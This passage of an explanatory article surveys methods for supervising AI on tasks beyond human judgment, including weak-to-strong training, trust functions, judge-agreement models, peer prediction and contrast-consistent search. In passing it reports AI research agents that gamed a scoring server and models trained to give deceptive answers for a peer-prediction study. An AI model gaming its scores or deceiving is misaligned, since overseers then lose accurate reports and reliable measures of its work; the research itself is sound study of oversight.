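Research strategy is closer to the tasks in question, and the evidence there is less encouraging. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built questions from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. In 79.2% of cases, GPT-5.4 correctly picked which of four possible approaches to a problem later worked, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. When asked whether an advance would happen by a certain date, it was right 49.1% of the time, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%. All six models also tended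 to predict that advances would come later than they did, by 9.5 months on average for GPT-5.4.

Wu and colleagues didn't train any models, so their results can't show what more training on checkable tasks would do. They do show that a model can be good at choosing a plausible method and still fail to predict whether the method will work, which a laboratory needs to know when choosing between research programmes.

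However, the low scores on the yes-or-no questions may partly reflect trouble with small changes of wording. GPT-5.4 was right only 50.3% of the time even about advances from before its knowledge cutoff, which its training data could have covered. Many of the questions with the answer "no" are slightly altered versions of real findings. One asks whether a drug will have an effect "without enhancing or prolonging" pain relief, when the real study found that the drug did enhance pain relief. Like planted bugs, these altered claims have known answers, but they may not resemble the research ideas that fail in practice.

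## Trusted labels on easier tasks

Most tasks that are too hard for people to judge have easier versions that people can label correctly. For example, a good reviewer can vouch for fifty lines of code but not for a million. People can also label the hard examples as best they can and accept some mistakes. Researchers have studied whether a capable model can learn the whole task from either kind of label.

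In easy-to-hard generalization, a model trains on easy examples with reliable labels, in the hope that it will also behave correctly on hard ones. In weak-to-strong generalization, it trains on examples of every difficulty, labelled by a supervisor less capable than itself. Some of these weak labels are wrong. Take the experts who could reliably judge 600 of 1,000 items, but made 200 mistakes when they labelled all of them. An easy-to-hard method would use the 600 correct labels and leave the other 400 items unlabelled, so the labelled items would not be a representative sample. A weak-to-strong method would use all 1,000 labels, including the 200 wrong ones.

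Both approaches rely on what the model already knows. Burns and colleagues argue that a model able to write complicated code probably also knows whether the code does what the user asked. The labels then only have to show the model which part of its knowledge people want. But correct labels on easy examples fit both a model that reports the truth and one that imitates human answers, so nothing guarantees that the model will learn to report the truth.

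### Measuring what the labels recover

Burns and colleagues measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR). A weak teacher labels the training examples, and a strong student learns from those labels. They also train a copy of the strong model on gold labels and use its score as the ceiling.

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

A student that is no better than its teacher gets 0, and one that does as well as with gold labels gets 1.

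Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters to teach one with 14 billion. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the teacher scored 83.8% and the student 88.1%, with a ceiling of 93.4%. The student therefore recovered 4.3 of the 9.6 points between the teacher and the ceiling, a PGR of 0.45.

A higher PGR doesn't always mean a better student. When Lang and colleagues used the much older GPT-2 as the teacher, the teacher scored 64.7% and the student 77.9%. The PGR was 13.2 / 28.7, or 0.46, even though the student was ten points less accurate. PGR can also be negative, as it was when one method produced a student that scored 2.7 points below its GPT-2 teacher on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, for a PGR of −0.11.

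PGR also counts what the student could already do before training. The figures below come from *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), which tested a student with 13 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The last column measures progress from the untrained student's performance instead of the teacher's.

| Model | Accuracy | PGR | Share of the student's possible improvement |
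|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 43.1% | 0 | – |
| Student before training | 73.8% | 0.81 | 0 |
| Student trained on weak labels | 74.7% | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Student trained on gold labels | 81.2% | 1 | 1 |

This student learned almost nothing from the weak labels, yet its PGR is 0.83. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report the measure in the last column. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) use a similar measure for easy-to-hard training in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*.

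### Weak labels on every example

In 2023 Burns and colleagues trained models from the GPT-4 family on labels from much smaller ones. In nearly every setting, the student models outperformed their teachers. Across 22 language tasks, the median performance gap recovered (PGR) was about 0.25 when the weakest teacher was paired with the strongest student. When the task was to predict which chatbot answer people prefer, PGR was usually only about 0.1.

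An extra "confidence loss" raised the 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It trains the student on a mixture of the teacher's label and the student's own current answer:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the teacher gives a statement a 60% chance of being true, the student predicts that it is false, and α is 0.5. The target is then 0.3, which is a shift toward the student's prediction. Distillation uses the same kind of mixture, but with predictions from a classifier trained on gold labels. This loss uses the student's own predictions, so mixing them in should help only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the teacher. This loss produced the negative score on BoolQ.

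The kind of mistake in the labels matters as much as the number of mistakes. When Burns and colleagues used random wrong labels, students became far more accurate than the labels, much as in the 2018 experiment with a weak classifier. When students could easily reproduce the teacher's mistakes, they improved little on the teacher. In the most extreme test, the researchers wrote the teacher's answer into every question, so the student only had to copy it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

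In experiments by Burns and colleagues, the largest student models copied their teacher's mistakes less than smaller students did, but nobody had trained them to predict what a small model would say. Language models do learn to predict what people say, so human mistakes may be much easier for them to copy. Burns and colleagues consider this difference a serious gap between their experiments and the real problem.

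Theory gives no general guarantee either. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in its statistical model, training on weak labels doesn't in general lead to the right answers, even with unlimited data. Adding labelled examples from another source generally doesn't solve the problem if those are biased too. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) argues that the usual training objective is flawed because a student would satisfy it best by matching the teacher or some target derived from it. Its method instead uses the teacher's improvement during training only to adjust the size of the student's updates.

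### Correct labels on the easy examples

Hase and colleagues divided science, maths and general-knowledge questions into easy and hard ones, using human measures such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. Models trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones usually achieved 70 to 100% of the improvement that came from training on hard questions. Easy questions could be the better choice for training when the hard ones had more labelling errors or cost more to label.

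Burns and colleagues got a less encouraging result with chess puzzles. They trained models on puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1300. The training often helped with puzzles rated up to about 1500, but on puzzles rated above 2000 the models did about as well as without it, or slightly worse.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured how hard questions are for language models instead of for people. They collected the answers of more than 4,000 models to each of six sets of questions and fitted a formula from educational testing:

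chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(model's ability − question's difficulty))

If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, its chance of answering correctly is 50%, and if its ability is two units higher, the chance is 88%. Kordi and colleagues sorted each dataset into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Training mostly helped only on neighbouring levels. When the gap was wide, the trained model sometimes did worse than the untrained one.

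The two studies disagree partly because people and models find different questions hard. Kordi and colleagues found little or no correlation between most human measures of difficulty and their own measure. A question from a higher school grade may be no harder for a model, so the "hard" questions in the 2024 study probably included many that the models found easy. Small training sets may also explain some of the weak results. One level of ARC, a school science test, has only 117 questions.

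For a task beyond human judgment, difficulty for people determines which examples can have reliable labels, while difficulty for the model affects how well the training carries over. If reviewers can't judge a large program only because reading it would take too long, it may be fairly easy for the model, and the 2024 results are a reasonable guide. If the program is also hard for the model, the results of Kordi and colleagues are more relevant.

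A hard example may also look different from the easy ones. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on short problems, such as plans with three steps, generally helped with longer problems of the same form. It helped little or even hurt when the same procedure appeared in a different form, although choosing the training data in two stages gave much better results.

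### Selecting the weak labels to trust

Easy-to-hard and weak-to-strong training can be combined. Gold labels on one set of questions can show when a weak teacher, or the student itself, is likely to be right. A program can use that information to select labels on another set.

Lang and colleagues used gold labels from ARC to train a classifier that predicts whether the strong student model can answer a question correctly. If the classifier's score is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the teacher's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. This raised the PGR on SciQ from 0.45 to 0.71.

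Most of that gain remained when Lang and colleagues removed the classifier and adjusted all the teacher's labels, with a PGR of 0.63. But like other methods that compare an example with its neighbours, this adjustment can confirm a mistake the teacher makes consistently.

The classifier also worked much better on some tasks than on others. Lang and colleagues measured its AUC, which is the chance that a question the model can answer gets a higher score than one it can't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The classifier trained on ARC had an AUC of 0.89 on SciQ but 0.48 on grade-school maths problems.

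Uzunoğlu and colleagues made a similar check on the teacher. For multiple-choice questions, their method works as follows:

1. The weak teacher answers about 100,000 questions from MMLU, a test covering many subjects, and gold labels show which answers are right.
2. A small network learns to predict whether an answer is right from the teacher's internal state at the end of that answer. This network is the trust function.
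3. The teacher answers questions from a different benchmark, and the trust function gives each answer a score.
4. The student trains on the answers with the highest scores, at most 2,000 per benchmark.

They used five target benchmarks and compared the result with training on the same number of gold labels from those benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The teacher was the smallest model in each family. The fourth column uses only labels on which two weak teachers agreed.

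| Student | Untrained | Random weak labels | Two teachers agree | Trust function | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 43.1 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 50.5 | 49.6 |
| OLMo2-7B | 65.1 | 69.3 | 70.9 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 76.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52.6 | 59.2 | 59.7 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1 | 74.0 | 74.1 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0 | 78.5 | 77.2 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
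| Qwen3-8B | 77.3 | 83.8 | 82.9 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.1 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

The trust function was statistically indistinguishable from gold labels for five of the eight students. It was significantly better for OLMo2-1B and significantly worse for OLMo2-13B and Qwen3-4B, but it never trailed by more than 0.6 points. Requiring two teachers to agree was much less reliable. It did worse than random weak labels for the three largest Qwen models and better for the other five students.

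The trust function predicted which answers were correct on the five benchmarks with an average AUC of 0.92, surprisingly higher than the 0.82 for trust functions trained and tested on the same benchmark. Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the larger number of MMLU questions. Overlap between the training and test benchmarks may also have contributed. MMLU has few training questions, and the standard file of about 100,000 that accompanies it contains questions from older tests, including ARC and OpenBookQA. If the researchers used that file, the trust function was trained on gold labels from three of the five target benchmarks. With the Qwen teacher, its AUC was at least 0.997 on those three, but 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA, a test of social common sense. The SciQ and SocialIQA figures are probably a better guide to how well it works on new questions.

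Transfer nearly disappeared when the form of the task changed. A trust function trained on chess puzzles had an AUC of 0.56 on multiple-choice questions. This is a problem for tasks that no human can judge, because gold labels may exist only for tasks of a different form. For example, a reviewer's verdicts on short programs may not show when the same reviewer is right about the results of an experiment.

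The maths experiments are closer to the hoped-for use because the trust function was trained on easier problems. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on MATH, a set of school competition problems, then used it to select a weak teacher's solutions to the harder problems of Omni-MATH. They tested the students on AIME, another competition, where the weakest teacher solved 4.3% of the problems. A Qwen student with four billion parameters solved 10.9% before training and 22.0% after training on the selected solutions, compared with 22.9% after training on gold labels and 19.6% after training on unselected weak labels.

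Qwen models can improve at maths even when the rewards are meaningless, so the researchers repeated the test with a Llama student, a Gemma teacher and a different set of problems. The selection clearly mattered in this case. The student's accuracy was 45.8% at the start. It fell to 43.0% with random weak labels but rose to 51.1% with the trust function, close to the 51.7% with gold labels.

Selection also removes most of the hard examples. With the weakest teacher, the trust function kept 239 of the 335 problems in the easiest band of Omni-MATH but only 14 of the 890 in the hardest, and only three of those 14 solutions were right. A filter that drops doubtful labels therefore turns weak-to-strong training largely into easy-to-hard training, where the student has to generalise to hard problems with few labelled examples of them.

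In chess, students trained on moves selected by a trust function, itself trained on other puzzles from the same website, did significantly better than with gold labels in four of eight cases. This was partly because the official answer isn't always the best move. About 5% of the selected moves differed from the official ones, and replacing them with the official moves made the students slightly worse. But two of the OLMo students solved only about 41% of puzzles after training on selected moves, compared with 53 and 55% after training on gold labels.

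### An automated search for better methods

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to train on weak labels. They gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a weak Qwen teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, a task on which Burns and colleagues had recovered little of the performance gap.

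Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates the teacher's error rates for each example without gold labels. It is a new version of the noise matrix:

1. The untrained strong model compares the two answers, A and B, under several prompt wordings and in both orders. Its average preference gives a first estimate of the probability that A is better.
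2. For each pair, the program records how confident the teacher is, how strong and how stable the strong model's preference is, and whether the two models agree.
3. It fits a formula that predicts the teacher's error rates from these features, choosing the values that make the teacher's actual labels most probable.
4. It combines the first estimate with the teacher's label by Bayes' rule and trains the student on the resulting probabilities.
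5. It repeats the estimates twice, using the trained student's predictions.

Suppose the strong model gives A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher chooses B. On pairs like this one, the formula says that the teacher chooses B 40% of the time when A is better and 70% of the time when B is better. Then

probability that A is better = 0.7 × 0.4 / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.57

The teacher's label favoured B, but the corrected label slightly favours A. If the teacher's choices on such pairs were no better than chance, the result would stay at 70%.

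Weak labels alone aren't enough to estimate error rates that vary from example to example. This method therefore assumes that the strong model's untrained predictions are evidence of the truth. That assumption fails when the two models share a mistake. Suppose A is better, but both models favour B because it is longer. If the strong model gives A a 30% chance and the error rates are the same as before, the method will be 80% confident in B.

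The method also needs the strong model to clearly prefer one answer. Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using comparisons between helpful answers. The best version gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They attribute this to the base model's preferences, which were too weak to correct many labels. If the strong model in the example gave A and B equal chances, the method would assign a 64% probability to B, the teacher's choice. They had asked the model only for a single letter, A or B, and suspect that its preferences would be clearer if it reasoned first.

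Other methods the agents found did better on new tasks, but not always. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much weaker for code.

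### Gold labels behind the experiments

All these experiments used gold labels that would not exist for a task beyond human judgment. Computing PGR requires such labels both to train the ceiling model and to score all three models.

| Experiment | Gold labels used in training | Gold labels used to choose methods or settings |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | To train the weak teachers | To compare methods during development |
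| Lang and colleagues | To train the weak teachers and the classifier | – |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | To train the trust functions | To set how many weak labels to keep |
| Wen and colleagues | To train the weak teacher | To score every method the agents submitted |

Training the weak teacher on gold labels is a reasonable way to imitate a person who has learned part of a task. However, the teacher's errors are then those of a small model trained on correct answers. People who have only seen each other's answers could make quite different errors.

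The choice of methods is harder to defend. Wen and colleagues removed the gold labels from the agents' workspace, but the agents could send predictions to a server and receive a PGR score as often as they liked. The researchers acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set. The agents also found ways to game the scoring.

Repeated scoring can produce apparent progress even if nobody cheats. Suppose 100 methods each have a true accuracy of 70%, and the test has 1,000 questions. If their random errors are independent, the highest score will be about 3.6 points too high. If the gap between teacher and ceiling is ten points, that adds 0.36 to the top method's PGR. Similar models make similar errors, so the real effect is usually smaller, and the strong result on maths suggests that the 0.97 was not mainly luck. But the agents still needed the scores to find out which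 ideas worked.

For trust functions, gold labels from the target benchmark set the number of weak labels to keep. Uzunoğlu and colleagues offer a replacement that uses a smaller labelled sample. On chess, they checked 3,000 of the teacher's answers and looked for a trust score above which at most 10% of the answers would be wrong. About 474 of the 3,000 passed the chosen threshold. With a sample that size, the usual margin of safety is

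√(log(1/0.1) / (2 × 474)) = 0.049

so at most 5.1% of the accepted answers could be wrong in the sample. This guarantee holds for a threshold fixed in advance. When the researchers corrected for having tried 3,000 thresholds, none of them met the 10% limit. The procedure worked on the remaining puzzles, but it brings back a trusted subset from the target distribution.

Without gold labels on the target task, researchers would have to choose a method by its results on other tasks. Anthropic hopes that methods that work across many fields could train AI systems to judge research that has no clear score. The transfer results so far are too uneven to rely on. The agents' second-best method looked excellent on conversations and good on maths, but it failed on code, and researchers needed gold labels to discover this.

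If a laboratory used that method to train a model to estimate whether another AI system has a hidden objective, it could measure only how often the model agreed with the laboratory's experts. A model that copied the experts' mistakes would therefore score higher than one that avoided them.

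## Agreement between imperfect judges

A laboratory with no gold labels for a task can have several judges, human or AI, label the same examples and measure how often they agree. If the judges' mistakes are unrelated, the laboratory can work out each judge's accuracy from the agreement rates alone.

### Accuracy from agreement

Suppose three judges decide whether each of many programs is safe. Half of the programs are safe, and each judge is as likely to be wrong about a safe program as about an unsafe one. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are 90% and 80% and their mistakes are independent, they agree on

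0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

of the programs. Let x be 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who guesses. Then, for any two independent judges,

2 × agreement rate − 1 = x₁ × x₂

If the third judge has an accuracy of 70%, the values of x are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4.

| Judges | Agreement rate | Product of their x values |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 74% | 0.48 |
| First and third | 66% | 0.32 |
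| Second and third | 62% | 0.24 |

Someone who sees only the votes can fill in this table and solve it for each judge. For the first judge,

x₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

so x₁ is 0.8 and the accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the other two.

But x₁ could also be −0.8. Judges with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree exactly as often, so the votes are also consistent with all three judges usually being wrong. As with vehicles P and Q, choosing between the two solutions requires one fact from outside the data, such as that the first judge is right more than half the time.

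Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked out a general method for errors in patient records. It allows any number of classes and gives each observer a separate noise matrix. The data-labelling company Toloka offers software that uses it to combine crowd workers' answers. The method works as follows:

1. It starts with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote.
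2. It compares each judge's labels with the guesses to estimate that judge's noise matrix.
3. It uses the matrices to calculate the probability of each possible true label for every item.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

Step 3 gives better judges more influence. If the first judge calls a program safe and the other two call it unsafe, the odds that it is safe are (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.3 / 0.7) = 0.96, or a probability of 49%. A majority vote would label the program unsafe.

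Two judges can be enough if they work on two different populations. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) considers two medical tests for the same disease. One population has five unknowns: each test's false positive and false negative rates, and the share of people who have the disease. The four possible pairs of results provide only three independent proportions. If the tests' error rates stay the same, a second population adds three more proportions but only one more unknown, its own share of sick people. There are then six proportions and six unknowns, and the equations can be solved if the disease is more common in one population than in the other.

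Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, with data from a school district and a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The method therefore worked well here, but this check relied on a gold standard, the culture.

### When the judges share a mistake

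Now suppose the three judges have the same blind spot. On 20% of the programs they all give the same wrong answer, and on the rest they behave as before. The first two judges then agree on 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.74 = 79.2% of the programs, and their product rises from 0.48 to 0.584. The other two products become 0.456 and 0.392. The calculation for the first judge is now

x₁² = 0.584 × 0.456 / 0.392 = 0.68

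which gives an accuracy of 91%. The true figure is 0.8 × 90% = 72%.

| Judge | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | 91% | 72% |
| Second | 85% | 64% |
| Third | 78% | 56% |

All three judges got worse, and the estimates for all three went up.

The votes would look the same if the 20% were easy programs that all three judged correctly. In that case the true accuracies would be 92%, 84% and 76%, close to the estimates. Neither more programs nor more judges with the same blind spot would help tell the two cases apart.

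Keeping only the labels on which all the judges agree does not protect against the blind spot. With it, 34% of the unanimous verdicts are wrong, compared with about 1% if the judges' mistakes were independent.

Biostatisticians have long known about this problem. They call the methods of Dawid and Skene and of Hui and Walter latent class models because the true class is hidden. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that the estimates can be biased if the model is wrong about how the tests' errors are related. With only a few tests, it may also be impossible to tell from the data which model is wrong. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the formulas for three tests and concludes that these formulas "clearly have no basis" when the tests' errors are not independent.

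*When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) gives an example in which researchers asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three questions about bad grades and checked the answers against the registrar's records. The table covers graduates who had received a D or an F and gives the percentage who did not report it.

| Question | According to the records | According to the latent class model |
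|---|---|---|
| Did you ever get a D or an F? | 26.2 | 2.1 |
| Did you ever get an unsatisfactory or failing grade? | 59.0 | 45.1 |
| What was your worst grade? | 25.0 | 1.2 |

People who hide or forget a bad grade when answering one question will probably do the same on the next, and the model counts their consistent answers as evidence of truth. In another of Spencer's examples, with three hearing tests, the model estimated false positive rates of 13%, 13% and 31%, but the true rates were 40%, 36% and 54%. Spencer explains that the model finds the division of people into two groups that best accounts for the test results, which may not be the division between people with and without the disease. Under common conditions, the division it finds makes the tests look at least as accurate as they are.

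Checking the model's fit doesn't reliably expose the problem. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 datasets with four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. Three standard checks detected a problem in 65 to 74% of cases, but they identified the right pair of tests only 10 to 12% of the time and flagged the two unrelated tests 50 to 65% of the time.

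A few gold labels help. Albert and Dodd later studied cases where researchers know the true disease status of some patients. According to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), knowing it for even a small percentage of patients made the estimates insensitive to the assumed relation between the tests.

### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction, a method from economics, uses agreement to reward honesty. It pays people for answers that help predict what others will answer, so nobody needs to know the truth. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied it to language models.

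Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant (the target) is to give the answer it gave, first without help and then after reading the answer of another participant (the source). The source's score is

log p(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log p(target's answer)

Suppose the expert gives a 50% chance that the target will call a program safe, and raises it to 80% after reading the source's answer. If the target does call it safe, the source scores log(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.47. If the answer had instead lowered the chance to 20%, the source would have scored −0.92. Each participant takes a turn as the source for every target, and the scores are added up.

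Qiu and colleagues show that honesty is an equilibrium under this rule, so no participant can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher average reward. But this result assumes that all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is (a shared prior). Qiu and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and prove an approximate version of the result without it. That version requires many participants and experts whose beliefs come from the same distribution and don't differ too much.

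"Honest" here means reporting what you believe, whether or not it's true. Suppose three participants overlook a flaw in a program and sincerely call it safe, while a fourth finds the flaw and calls it unsafe. With the same numbers, each "safe" earns 0.47 whenever the target also said "safe", and the correct answer loses 0.92 each time. Honesty might still be the fourth participant's best strategy on average over many questions, but on this one the correct answer gets the lowest score. Training on the scores would teach a model to prefer the mistake. If all four overlook the flaw, the scores have no correct answer to reward.

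The guarantee covers lies but not false beliefs that everyone shares. Qiu and colleagues point out that a well-informed source can sometimes predict where others will go wrong. An answer that explained why most reviewers would miss the flaw might therefore score well for predicting their mistake rather than for being right.

In their main experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters to give deceptive answers. They then retrained it using peer prediction scores and no gold labels. The expert was a model with 135 million parameters, and the answers came from four copies of Llama, one of which was instructed to deceive. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of an AI judge, even one with seven billion parameters.

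The size of the expert mattered in a surprising way. In a separate test with participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues measured the correlation between each answer's score and whether it was correct:

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
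| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

All the correlations are low, partly because an answer can only be right or wrong while scores vary continuously. Peer prediction did better with small experts. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't solve the question and must rely on the source's answer, so a misleading answer incurs a larger penalty. With the largest expert, however, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several models on tasks with known answers to choose the expert, so the method still needs some gold labels.

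The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge.

No experiment tested a sincere mistake shared by all participants, but the tests with several deceptive participants come close, because models that lie in similar ways resemble models that share a false belief. With four participants and a seven-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive models outscored the honest ones once at least two were deceptive. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, the honest models still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

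### How often language models make the same mistakes

These methods would be safer if different language models made unrelated mistakes. Researchers have measured this by comparing the models' answers with gold labels and calculating ρ, the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both judges are always wrong on the same items. A panel of n judges is then worth about

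n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The gold labels were the majority answers of 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model (71.8%), whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

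Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 judges even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, and to 2.0 on a test with clearer answers. If human annotators are treated as interchangeable, ten of them would be equivalent to an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 judges.

Dawid and Skene's method did little to improve the panel's results. It scored 70.7% on this task, slightly below the majority vote, and 89.5% on another task, where the majority vote scored 88.7%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

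Adding more models hardly helps, either. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), a panel of 32 models was worth only 2.0 to 2.2 independent judges on three similar tasks. Swapping one or two of the strongest models for weaker ones raised both this number and the panel's accuracy, because the strong models duplicated each other.

Better models don't solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers hundreds of models, found that more accurate models make more similar errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same with much newer ones. Their judges chose the better of two answers in 400 pairs with known labels:

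| Panel | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models, including those three | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| The six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

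GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. They made few mistakes, so this did little harm to their majority vote, but it would matter more on harder tasks. On a set of comparisons about safety, their average accuracy was 71%, the correlation was 0.60, and the majority was right only 68% of the time.

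Hossain and colleagues found that the correlation between strong models' errors hardly changed when they adjusted for question difficulty, as measured by the small models' answers. This suggests that strong models don't share errors simply because only the hardest questions are left, but Hossain and colleagues don't know the cause. Combining strong and weak models gives more independent errors, but three strong models can still beat a larger and more varied panel, as the table shows.

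Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose more independent models without gold labels. They collected 50 replies to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. To measure how similar the patterns in two models' text were, they calculated how much better the replies compress together than separately, after allowing for how often each character appears. They then tested the models on ten benchmarks and counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance. The average was 0.167 for pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for pairs with the least similar ones. Similarity in meaning did not predict shared errors. Choosing models with dissimilar patterns might therefore remove about half of the shared errors, although they haven't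 tested whether this improves a panel.

Sometimes the models agree because the gold label is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes seven test questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of them, the official answer was mistaken or more than one option was correct. When nearly all models choose the same answer and it differs from the gold label, that is a good reason to check the label, but the check still requires someone who can tell which answer is right.

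Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to measure the judges' accuracy and find the mistakes they share.

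## Consistency within the model's own answers

Researchers can also compare one model's answers with each other, instead of comparing several judges. The idea is that a capable model already represents the right answers to many questions, including some that people can't judge. It doesn't always give those answers because it learned from human text, which contains misconceptions, and from raters, who reward answers that look right. But true statements are consistent with each other, so a statement and its negation can't both be true. If that consistency is enough to find the truth among everything else the model represents, researchers don't need labels.

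### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for the truth in a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes a text. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works as follows:

1. It turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
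2. It runs the model on both and records the activations.
3. It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and does the same for "No". This is meant to remove the effect of the last word.
4. It trains a probe, a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The weights amount to a direction in the space of activations.

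If the two statements get the scores p⁺ and p⁻, the loss is

loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the scores add up to one. The second is small when at least one score is close to zero, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything.

| Score for "Yes" | Score for "No" | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
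| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The last two rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers. As with vehicles P and Q, the data can't determine which side is "true" and which is "false". In tests, Burns, Ye and colleagues used whichever direction gave the higher accuracy, which requires gold labels. They suggest that conjunctions could in principle identify the "true" side, since "A and B" is true less often than A alone.

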